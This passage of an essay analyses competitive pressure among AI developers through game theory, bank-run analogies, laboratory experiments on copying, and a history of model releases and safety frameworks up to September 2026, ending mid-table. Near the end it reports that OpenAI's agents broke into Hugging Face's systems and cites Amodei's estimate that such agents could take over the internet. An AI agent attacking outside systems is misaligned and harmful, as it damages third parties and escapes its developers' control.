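Then one rival launches. If the other three keep testing, the developer should too, because three-quarters of its rivals are still testing. But it must now be 89% sure that each of the three will continue, because one more release would cut the share to half, which is too low. The launch makes testing depend on much more trust, though it doesn't by itself make releasing the better response. Any developer that loses that trust and releases adds to the pressure on the rest.

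A rumour could start a rush even if nobody believed it. Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and B hears that A is about to launch. B knows this is false but thinks there is a 40% chance that A will worry about B's reaction and release first. B can then be no more than 60% sure that A will test, which is below the two-thirds B needs to test as well, so B releases.

Bank runs and rushed AI releases both involve self-fulfilling expectations and the fear of being last. The last depositor in the queue may get nothing, and a developer gets its lowest payoff when it is the only one to test. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players took more risks when they were behind.

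But a developer that moves last loses less than a depositor who does. The bank in Diamond's example has a fixed pool of money, which runs out at the 79th withdrawal, whereas a developer that launches three months late can still win customers. If testing while a rival releases were worth 1.6 instead of 1, a developer would need to be only 44% sure that its rival would also test, and Test would be risk dominant. A rush can therefore start more easily when a late developer can win back less of the market.

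Developers are also few enough to talk to each other, unlike the customers of a large bank, but talk may not be enough. A developer that plans to release gets 2.5 if its rival tests and 2 if it doesn't, so it gains if it can persuade its rival to test by promising to test too. Morris and Shin explain that players with this motive can't simply announce the truth and be believed, although talk that reveals some of what they know may help. If a developer that planned to release didn't care what its rival did, honest announcements could lead both to test whenever testing was better for both.

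Finally, a model takes months to build, whereas a depositor can withdraw money in minutes, so a rumour can bring forward only releases that are nearly ready. Developers also often have time to find out whether the rumour is true. The slower pace has a disadvantage too, because a company can secretly cut its testing short months before launch, while depositors can see the queue at the bank.

### Promises that stop a run

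A bank can prevent the run in Diamond's example by announcing that it will pay only the first 25 people who come early. Everyone else then gets 1.81 by waiting, whatever the others do, so nobody has a reason to rush and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Diamond and Dybvig show that the limit can be anywhere between 25% of deposits and the tipping point of 56.25%.

This remedy, known as suspension of convertibility, requires the bank to know how many people really need cash. If 35 people need it and the bank pays only 25, ten go without. Diamond and Dybvig cite Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's view that the Federal Reserve may have made the runs of the 1930s worse by preventing banks from suspending payments earlier.

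With deposit insurance, the government promises that depositors will get their money even if everyone withdraws. If all 100 people in the example demanded 1.28, the bank would be 28 short. Depositors who can wait do so because they trust the government to cover the shortfall, and so the government pays nothing. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a government can make this promise more easily than a private insurer, because it can raise taxes when it needs the money, while an insurer must keep reserves. The number of countries with deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after their paper, according to the Cato Institute.

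An equivalent promise for developers would compensate a company that keeps testing while its rival makes a risky release. In the coordination game, a payment of just over 1 point would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. If the global-games argument is right, just over half a point would be enough, because testing would become risk dominant. In either case, the guarantor would pay nothing if both developers believed the promise and tested.

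The same guarantee would fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer does better by releasing even if its rival tests. With compensation of just over 1 point, one developer would release, the other would test and claim the compensation, and the guarantor would pay every time. Frequent claims would therefore be a sign that developers have a reason to release regardless of what their rivals do.

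A guarantor would need enough money to cover the revenue of a leading AI company, and a fund financed by developers would have to hold that sum in advance. The guarantor would also need to know which companies were really delaying for safety tests, since a company whose model was late or disappointing could call the delay safety work. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which adapts international bank rules to AI, proposes that developers publish their computing use, safety results and incident counts, and that regulators employ enough technical experts to check this information. A guarantee would depend on similar checks, although these proposals don't include compensation.

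The commitment would also have to be binding. Diamond and Dybvig point out that a central bank that is free to choose whether to rescue banks can itself cause runs if depositors begin to doubt that it will. Careful developers would have the same doubt about a government that promised only to consider helping them.

Insurance can also encourage recklessness. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains that insured depositors are less likely to run, so a bank can make risky investments without alarming them. Compensation for developers should therefore cover losses from waiting and never losses from a release, because covering release losses would reward the risky releases it is meant to prevent.

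Governments could also copy suspension. For example, a rule could bar other developers from releasing a comparable model without outside approval for two months after one developer makes a risky release. Those developers would not need to guess what the others will do during that time. Like a bank that pays only 25 people, the rule would hold back some companies with good reasons to go ahead, including those whose models were safe and ready. It would also not affect the model already released.

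Faster safety research would not fully replace such promises. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the hazard rises steadily the further capabilities exceed the safety threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as developers can advance capabilities.

If a rush spreads because people misread what others do, information may be more useful than a guarantee. In some models of bank runs, uninformed depositors take a queue as evidence that the bank is in trouble. Devenow and Welch cite a history of American bank runs for the claim that governments and private institutions stopped runs from spreading between banks by releasing information. A developer that hears a false rumour about its own plans could likewise let an outside evaluator confirm that its tests are still under way. Every rival would need to know that the others had heard this too, because a rival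 told privately would still wonder what the rest believed.

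## What do laboratory experiments show about copying?

Outsiders rarely know what a developer believed when it copied a rival. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs and know what evidence each participant had, so they can often tell a sensible response from a mistake. One recent experiment staged an AI race, while most of the others test how people learn from each other's choices.

### A race between paired strangers

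In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired people online and asked them to represent rival companies. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved it one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player more points in that round. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

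Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels. Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

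They then searched 2,888 decisions by 338 people for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's previous move. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do so were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (the regression coefficients were 0.61 to 0.64), which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. People who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, but the evidence for this weakened once the regression included the events of the previous round.

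The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This result was statistically significant in one version of the regression but not in another. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction.

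The link with the rival's move is also hard to interpret because the rival was responding to the player throughout the race, so Domingos and Han call it an association rather than a cause. Their preregistered regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others. In that analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. This method may understate copying, because two people who copy each other are likely to become a reckless pair or a careful one.

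### Why a noisy model fits best

Domingos and Han used an evolutionary model based on the Fermi rule to explain these choices. It keeps the three strategies from Han and colleagues' original race model (Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe) and adds Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which, like Conditionally Safe, copies the rival's last move but starts with Unsafe.

When selection is strong, players nearly always adopt the better strategy. Always Unsafe then dominates at a maximum risk of 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which repeated the experiment with language models, gives the corresponding rates of Unsafe play as 99%, 98% and 2%. Real participants were far from these extremes.

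The model fits the participants' choices best when selection is very weak (β = 0.01) and players pick a strategy at random 5% of the time. With selection this weak, a player who compares two strategies that differ by 50 points adopts the better one only 62% of the time, so all four strategies remain common. If they were equally common, half of all choices would be Unsafe at any level of risk, because each strategy has a counterpart with Safe and Unsafe swapped. Such a noisy model fits because the observed rates, 56% to 64%, are close to half.

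The good fit is therefore weak evidence that people imitated success. Each participant also played only one race and saw only one rival's earnings, so they had few successful choices to imitate.

### Would rational players have made the same choices?

Copying a rival's last move looks like a habit, but it can also be a best response. Suppose first that players could choose only between Always Safe and Always Unsafe. Over the nine rounds that a race lasts on average, their expected payoffs in points would be:

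| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk is 60% or 90%, a player does best by matching the rival, as in the coordination game. Domingos and Han calculate that both matching outcomes are equilibria when the maximum risk is between about 52% and 92%. Copying in these two groups is therefore consistent with both rational coordination and habit.

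The lack of difference between the two groups is harder to explain. When the maximum risk is 60%, a player needs to be about 68% sure that the rival will be safe for Always Safe to be the better choice. At 90%, being about 3% sure is enough, because Always Unsafe earns so little even against an unsafe rival. People who weighed these payoffs carefully should have played safe much more often at 90%, unless they had almost no trust in their rivals.

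Players could also change their behaviour during a race, which makes the comparison less clear. At 90%, a player who starts Safe and then matches an Always Unsafe rival finishes half a step behind. Because only winners face the risk, this player keeps an average of 16.6 points, more than twice what Always Unsafe would earn. Of the four strategies, Conditionally Safe is the only equilibrium at 90%, while Always Unsafe and Conditionally Antisocial Safe are the only equilibria at 60%. Allowing players to copy therefore removes the safe equilibrium at 60%.

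At 10%, copying a Safe rival is harder to describe as rational. Always Unsafe earns more than Always Safe against either kind of rival, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones, so the players gain nothing by rewarding each other's restraint. Yet participants chose Safe in 36% of decisions. They may have wanted to be fair, or disliked choosing an option called Unsafe. They may also have feared losing everything, although their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The published regressions estimate a single copying effect for all three groups, so we can't tell how much participants copied at 10%.

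The experiment differs most from the feared AI disaster in how it treats risk. A player's Unsafe choices could never wipe out the rival's earnings, and the loser faced no risk of a setback. If the risk were shared, the leader's Unsafe choices would also endanger the other player, so staying slightly behind would offer no protection.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race against copies of themselves. They tested whether a model could follow the game only on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it is unknown how well the other seven understood the race. Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round, but it worked out the players' new positions correctly only 22% of the time and the expected payoffs only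 17% of the time.

The AI models varied widely in how often they chose Unsafe. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano did so 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano's rate of 54% nearly matched the human average of 56%, but its choices followed a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race, then measured how much each fact contributed to its predictions. The rival's last move provided 48% of the predictive weight for people but 7% for GPT-5.4-nano.

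Even for people, the program's accuracy was only 54% when Safe and Unsafe choices were weighted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. Copying was the strongest pattern it found in human behaviour, which was still mostly unpredictable.

Researchers could easily mistake a shared response to risk for copying. Claude Opus 5, playing against another copy of itself, chose Unsafe nearly every time when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both copies reacted to the risk in the same way, so each one's last move predicted the other's next choice. The rival's last move carried 43% of the weight in predicting Opus 5's choices, almost as much as for people. Two developers with similar methods could also seem to copy each other because they respond to risk in the same way.

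The models' choices depended more on their instructions than on any fixed attitude to risk. When Pham and colleagues raised the company executive's described willingness to take risks from the lowest of six levels to the highest, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In their races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano's Unsafe rate was 16%, 27% and 22% respectively, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed between 84% and 87%. These races don't isolate the effect of competition, because adding a player also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

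The replication is poor evidence of how companies behave. The game leaves out investors, regulators and harm to the public, and the prompt largely determines how reckless a simulated executive is. At most, the results give researchers a reason to be cautious about using language models in place of human participants.

### Do people follow others too much or too little?

The race experiment mixes competition with learning. Cascade experiments remove the competition, usually by paying each person only for a correct guess. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first cascade experiment in 1997. Six people guessed in turn which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Each person saw any earlier guesses and a private signal that was right about two times in three.

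Anderson and Holt's results were close to the theory. Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider (2007) reviewed the experiment alongside 11 others in *Herding with and without payoff externalities*, and report that 92% of Anderson and Holt's participants' decisions were the ones rational people would make if everyone before them had also been rational. When the theory predicted that participants would go against their own signal and join a cascade, they did so 73% of the time.

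People may have good reason to follow others less often than the theory predicts, because earlier guessers make mistakes. To account for this, Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 experiments and calculated which choice would have earned the most, given how people had behaved. When following others would have earned more, most people still followed their own signal. The average person abandoned it only when the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, whereas a rational person would abandon it at anything above even odds. In these situations people earned only 53% of what they could have, which Weizsäcker describes as barely better than choosing at random.

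In 2013, the economists Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel rechecked Weizsäcker's analysis with an improved measure. According to *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, FORRT's record of attempts to reproduce the study, they concluded that people still departed from rational expectations, but by significantly less than Weizsäcker had estimated.

These findings count against cascades as an explanation of risky releases. If executives behave like the participants, a developer with a bad test result would give it too much weight when its rivals' releases suggested that releasing was safe, and so would be slow to follow them.

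Once a cascade is under way, people seem to make the opposite error. Drehmann and colleagues cite work by Kübler and Weizsäcker on six studies. In five of them, people were more willing to abandon their own signal later in a cascade than earlier. Participants seem to have given more weight to a longer run of identical choices, even though decisions made within a cascade add no evidence.

### Adding when they should subtract

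In most cascade experiments, following the majority is the right choice, so people who count the same evidence more than once lose little. *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018) used a task in which this mistake would be visible and costly.

Each of 168 students received a private number, the difference between the number of heads and tails in 100 coin flips. Participants then estimated the sum of their own number and the numbers of everyone who had made an estimate in earlier periods. They could see all the earlier estimates but not the numbers behind them. The task required only arithmetic and a correct idea of how others had reached their estimates, not knowledge of probability.

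In the easier version, participants moved one at a time. If everyone reasons correctly, each estimate already contains all the earlier numbers, so the next person only has to add her own number to the latest estimate. Participants did this 75% of the time. When they didn't, they usually gave too much weight to earlier estimates, and their errors affected everyone who came after them. In one game, several people added up all the previous estimates, and the total passed 1,800 before later players corrected it. From the fourth person on, only 17% of estimates were exactly right, even though most people had applied the correct rule to the estimate they saw. Participants still earned £18.25 on average, more than the £16.99 they would have earned by ignoring one another.

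In the harder version, four people moved at a time. Suppose the first four have numbers that add up to 10, and the next four have numbers that add up to 2. Each member of the second group correctly adds 10 to their own number, so the second group's estimates add up to 42, which counts the first group's total four times. A person in the third period should therefore subtract 30 from 42, which leaves 12, and then add her own number. Someone who added all eight estimates would start from 52.

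This is the anti-imitation that Eyster and Rabin had described in theory. Participants did it in 16% of all the cases that required it, and in 35% of the clearest cases, which came in the third period. In most games, the final estimates were at least ten times as far from zero as they should have been. On average, participants would have earned substantially more by ignoring others' estimates and entering their own number.

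Eyster and colleagues caution that adding numbers differs from judging real behaviour. People might avoid the error in more familiar settings, or make it more often when the logic is harder to see. The harder version of the task resembles a group of developers that release at about the same time after watching the same earlier releases.

These results are compatible with Weizsäcker's. People may give too little weight to others who disagree with them and still fail to notice when a large group relies on the same evidence. Eyster and colleagues mention an experiment by March and Ziegelmeyer in which both tendencies appeared. People with very accurate private information tended to lose out when a large enough crowd of less-informed players contradicted them.

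### When copying helps people read the evidence

Copying can also correct mistakes. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) put people in groups of eight and asked them to guess over 20 rounds whether an urn held 60% red balls or 60% green balls. Each member saw a new draw every round. In one treatment, members also saw everyone else's draws. In another, they saw both the draws and everyone's past guesses.

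The guesses added no evidence, since everyone already had the draws they were based on. Rational people would do equally well whether or not they saw the guesses, and people who counted redundant evidence would do worse if they saw them. But those who saw the guesses were correct about 5% more often, and they agreed with one another more.

The advantage came largely from cases where the numbers of red and green draws were similar. In these cases, people who saw others' guesses chose the majority colour 79% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw only the draws. People who saw the guesses relied on them heavily when the draws were close and almost ignored them when the draws clearly favoured one colour. Copying let them benefit from other people's counts when they were unsure of their own.

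This is a reason not to treat all copying by AI developers as a failure. If rivals had published their test results, a developer unsure how to interpret them could reasonably give some weight to other companies' conclusions. But the members of these groups all wanted to know the same thing and gained nothing by misleading each other, which is not true of competing companies.

Agranov and colleagues also ran treatments in which people kept their draws private. Participants did better when they could see others' guesses than when they were alone, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. When the draws were public, larger groups did better.

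### Paying people to match one another

Developers learn from each other and compete at the same time. Drehmann and colleagues studied learning and payoffs together in an internet experiment, in which people in groups of 20 took turns choosing between investments A and B. Only one investment was successful, and choosing it earned 10 points. Everyone knew that A had a 55% chance of success, and each person also received a private tip that was right 60% of the time.

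Some groups played under rules that made a person's payoff depend on how many others chose the same investment. The table shows the average number of people in a row who made the same choice:

| Payoff in addition to the 10 points | Run of A choices | Run of B choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Gain 0.4 for each other person who agrees | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| Gain 1 for each other person who agrees | 4.4 | 4.5 |
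| Gain 0.4 for each later person who agrees | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Pay 0.4 for each earlier person who agrees | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Pay 1 for each earlier person who agrees, gain 1 for each later one | 1.7 | 1.6 |

When each match earned 1 point, a person could earn up to 19 points by agreeing with everyone, nearly twice the reward for being right. Copying became common, and the majority after only two choices was usually the majority at the end. Without extra payoffs, the first two choices barely predicted the outcome. Drehmann and colleagues ran the 1-point treatment with only six groups, but the effect was large.

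Private tips were equally reliable under all these rules, so the differences in copying came from the payoffs. This is some of the clearest evidence that people copy more when copying is rewarded and less when it is penalised. However, the experiment rewarded agreement directly, so it doesn't show whether a rival's risky release makes a matching release more profitable.

Participants were also short-sighted. When people earned more if later participants agreed with them, early movers should have thought about what others would do next, but these groups behaved much like those with no extra payoffs. This could help explain the first release in the coordination game, where a developer that foresaw its rival's response would have kept testing. A developer that considers only what rivals have already done might release anyway and be surprised when they follow.

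In another treatment, people could see how much each predecessor had earned in two earlier, unrelated decisions, and they tended to copy the highest earner. This had little effect on how well they did, because the highest earners were right 62% of the time and the average participant 56%. The share of decisions that matched the theory was 66% with or without the earnings information.

### From small stakes to the boardroom

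Participants in the race experiment could earn a bonus of at most £5, and those in the urn experiment received $20 for a correct guess and $5 for a wrong one. An executive's decision may involve billions of dollars. Larger stakes would probably eliminate some errors, because a company can pay analysts to calculate the payoffs of a race or find out which rivals relied on the same evaluation. The error rates in these experiments are therefore not estimates of how often boards make the same mistakes.

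Professional experience may change behaviour too. Drehmann and colleagues recruited 267 consultants from the firm McKinsey, who knew that everyone else in their groups was also a consultant. When the theory predicted that they would go against their own tip and join a cascade, they did so only 16% of the time, compared with 34% for the other participants. In another experiment they cite, professional traders also joined cascades less often than students. If executives are similar, a rival's apparent confidence may sway them less. But the consultants were playing for a chance to win a restaurant voucher, and we can learn little about how they would respond to losing customers from their reluctance to follow others' information.

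The experiments also leave out pressures that may lead executives to copy more. Most participants were strangers who made anonymous decisions, so they had no careers to protect or shareholders to face, and these studies can't measure reputational herding. Participants also didn't have to persuade colleagues. A board might catch one director's error in discussion, or its members might all defer to a confident chief executive.

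Some results are still useful to boards because they don't depend on the size of the stakes. Participants counted the same evidence several times even though they knew exactly who had seen what and needed only simple arithmetic. Directors who learn that four rivals have released a model have a harder task, because they don't know which rivals relied on the same tests. Unlike the participants, though, they can have their staff find this out before they vote.

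## What does the record of AI developers show?

Researchers who study real companies can't set the payoffs or control who knows what. Two AI developers that release models in the same month may be copying each other, or both may have received new chips, read the same research or come under pressure from the same investors. In 1993 the economist Charles Manski called this difficulty the reflection problem. Someone who doesn't know how mirrors work can't tell, just by watching, whether a person's movements cause their reflection's movements or the reverse.

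More data on developers' speeds may not show how much they copy each other. Suppose two identical developers each choose a speed of *u* + *b* × (the rival's speed), where *u* stands for everything that affects both of them and *b* measures copying. Both end up at a speed of *u*/(1 − *b*). If new chips raise *u* by 1 point and *b* is 0.5, both developers speed up by 2 points. They also speed up by 2 points if the chips raise *u* by 2 points and nobody copies, so the two cases look identical in any record of their speeds.

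An event that directly affects only one developer is more informative. Suppose a flaw in A's model lowers A's speed by 1 point and has no direct effect on B. If *b* is 0.5, A ends up 1.33 points slower and B 0.67 points slower. If *b* is 0, B doesn't slow down at all.

Even a good estimate of *b* would not explain why B copies. For that, researchers need to compare what the different explanations predict:

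| Explanation | When a developer moves | Response to credible news of danger | What would reverse its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause, no copying | After the same event as its rivals, in any order | Reacts to the news, whatever rivals do | The end of the shared cause |
| Competition | After a rival that can take its customers | Little, unless the news affects its own payoffs | A penalty, or in some games a rival's restraint |
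| Information cascade | After rivals whose models carry similar risks | Goes back to trusting its own tests | Publication of rivals' test results |
| Fear of being wrong alone | After respected rivals, even those with different customers | Waits for another company to admit the danger | A respected company changing course |
| Rule of thumb | After the same cue every time | Little, until a company it copies visibly suffers | A visible loss at that company |

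The reasons developers give are weaker evidence than any of these, because an executive who copied a rival out of fear would probably still tell the public that customers wanted the product.

### Releases that followed a rival's

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had built a similar chatbot, LaMDA, but kept it from the general public, and in December its executives told staff that a company of Google's standing had more to lose than a start-up if a chatbot gave wrong answers. That month, the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google announced its chatbot Bard, one day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine using OpenAI's technology. The promotional material for Bard contained an error about a space telescope, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in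 a day.

Google was almost certainly reacting to ChatGPT, because it changed course within weeks of explaining its caution. Its motive is less clear. Microsoft could now take search customers from Google, which changed its payoffs. Google had also learned that millions of people would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes, and it could expect less blame for a faulty chatbot once another company had released one.

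According to The New York Times, Microsoft executive Sam Schillace wrote in an internal email that it would be a fatal error to worry just then about things the company could fix later. Schillace argued that when the industry shifts to a new technology, the first company with a product wins in the long run because it started first. This is an argument about payoffs, but Schillace presented it as a general law without working out whether it held for chatbots. The email could therefore illustrate either competition or the use of a rule of thumb.

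In later episodes, an observer could easily mistake a planned release for a copied one. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would bring some releases forward, and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. But Altman had already said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January.

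In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a code red too, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the code red had helped but was not the reason the model came out that week. A company has an interest in denying that it rushed, so her statement doesn't settle whether the code red determined the timing.

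None of these dates shows that a developer skipped safety work. The Financial Times came closer to showing this in April 2025, when it reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate models, rather than the months they once had. People familiar with the tests blamed competition. Days later, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave a different reason for faster testing. It said the company could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and was automating its evaluations to keep up. Both accounts may be true. To distinguish between them, researchers would need a list of the tests OpenAI had planned and the tests it finished.

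### Written rules for responding to rivals

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also promised that if it relaxed its requirements in response to a rival releasing a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. This promise is in addition to the conditions described at the start.

This condition limits how far copying can go. Suppose we score safeguards from 0 to 100, and OpenAI's are at 80. If a rival released a model with safeguards at 50, OpenAI could drop to 51 but no lower. A rival with the same rule couldn't respond by going lower, because its safeguards would already be weaker than OpenAI's, so two companies with this rule can't keep lowering each other's safeguards. But if a careless third company released a model at 10, each could drop to 11 if it could show that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

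Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to this rule. The most obvious objection is that OpenAI would itself judge whether it had met its own conditions.

Other developers wrote similar rules. Anthropic wrote in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that in that case it would press the American government for regulation. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

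In game theory, these are conditional strategies, but they differ in their first move. OpenAI and Anthropic described starting carefully and relaxing after a rival's lapse, like the Conditionally Safe teams in the evolutionary models. Google DeepMind's wording left open whether it would start carefully if its rivals did not.

OpenAI and Anthropic also treated a rival's careless release as making the world more dangerous. In an information cascade, a developer would instead take the release as a sign of safety. The published rules therefore support an explanation based on payoffs, although a company that copied its rivals for reassurance would be unlikely to publish that as a rule.

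In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were moving ahead quickly.

OpenAI moved in the other direction that summer. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting its framework and tightening its safeguards after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing use, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the April 2025 framework when it rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as the company's first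 with "Critical" hacking abilities.

Executives have also made conditional offers in person. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought he would. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer slower progress, but thought an enforceable agreement with rival states would be hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he expected that companies such as his and Hassabis's could work out a slower pace between themselves.

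Amodei coupled his offer with a pessimistic forecast. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the leading developers, read an essay Amodei published that month as saying that others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* disagreed with the conclusion that Anthropic should therefore keep racing. In either the prisoner's dilemma or the coordination game, a developer could sincerely make such an offer, expect rivals to go ahead, and keep racing. To tell the games apart, we need to see what a developer does when a rival holds back.

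### Nine hours in September

On Saturday, 12 September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to slow the improvement of AI capabilities. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York and that Elon Musk, who controls the developer xAI, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct.

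For Altman and Hassabis, the order of events counts against reading this as a reverse cascade, in which each leader sets aside his own judgement to follow the last. In an interview on the Friday, before the essay appeared, Altman said that safety work would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) gives the new date as 2027. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Altman also said people at OpenAI had been discussing a slower pace for weeks.

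Hassabis proposed an industry standards body in July. It would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing the body before the alarm of September.

Musk is a more plausible example of imitation, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. But his position had changed less than his first message suggested. He soon added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

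The leaders may simply have responded to the same incidents. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He estimated that a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic had also found less severe incidents of its own, so it didn't need to rely on OpenAI's experience.

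Both companies had also slowed some of their work before Amodei's essay appeared. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Anthropic stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The technology writer M.G. Siegler noticed the lull at the time. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he compared it to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake, except that the AI companies had no formal agreement.

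The incidents explain why the leaders were worried by August, but public events probably explain why they all spoke on one Saturday in September. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Each company's leaders could learn from the signatures that many people at rival companies shared their doubts.

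On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Members of Congress from both parties responded. Coxon thought that "warning shots" such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements among American developers more viable. Every company knew the others had seen these events, as with the news that sets off a bank run. Amodei's essay then gave the companies a text to endorse and a first step that each could take without waiting for the rest.

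Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leader can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. But the same motive should have led the companies that were behind to object, and Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call, perhaps hoping to catch up while the leaders held back. Investors didn't reward the companies either. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, notes that AI stocks fell the following week and describes investors' reactions as a strong incentive against slowing down.

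The developers all had a political reason to join in. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly committing to safety may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. After Amodei, Musk and Altman had spoken, silence from Google DeepMind would have been conspicuous. Fear of standing alone may therefore have spread caution among developers that day, as it did among the New England banks that admitted their losses together.

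Shared evidence and a public occasion explain the September statements better than a cascade does. The political and commercial motives are harder to assess, because the endorsers gave up so little by voicing support.

### What the companies released afterwards

David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that Saturday night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they were in a coordination game, they would accept as long as each trusted the other to slow down too. Martin thinks they saw themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither would slow down without assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage. But in a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by not slowing down, whatever the other does, so assurance wouldn't be enough. The reluctance Martin describes therefore fits a coordination game better.

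TechRadar observed that none of the companies had named a model that would arrive later because of the call. Anthropic and OpenAI had also released their strongest models earlier that month. The following weeks brought both restraint and new products:

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September | OpenAI discloses six more incidents involving its agents | |
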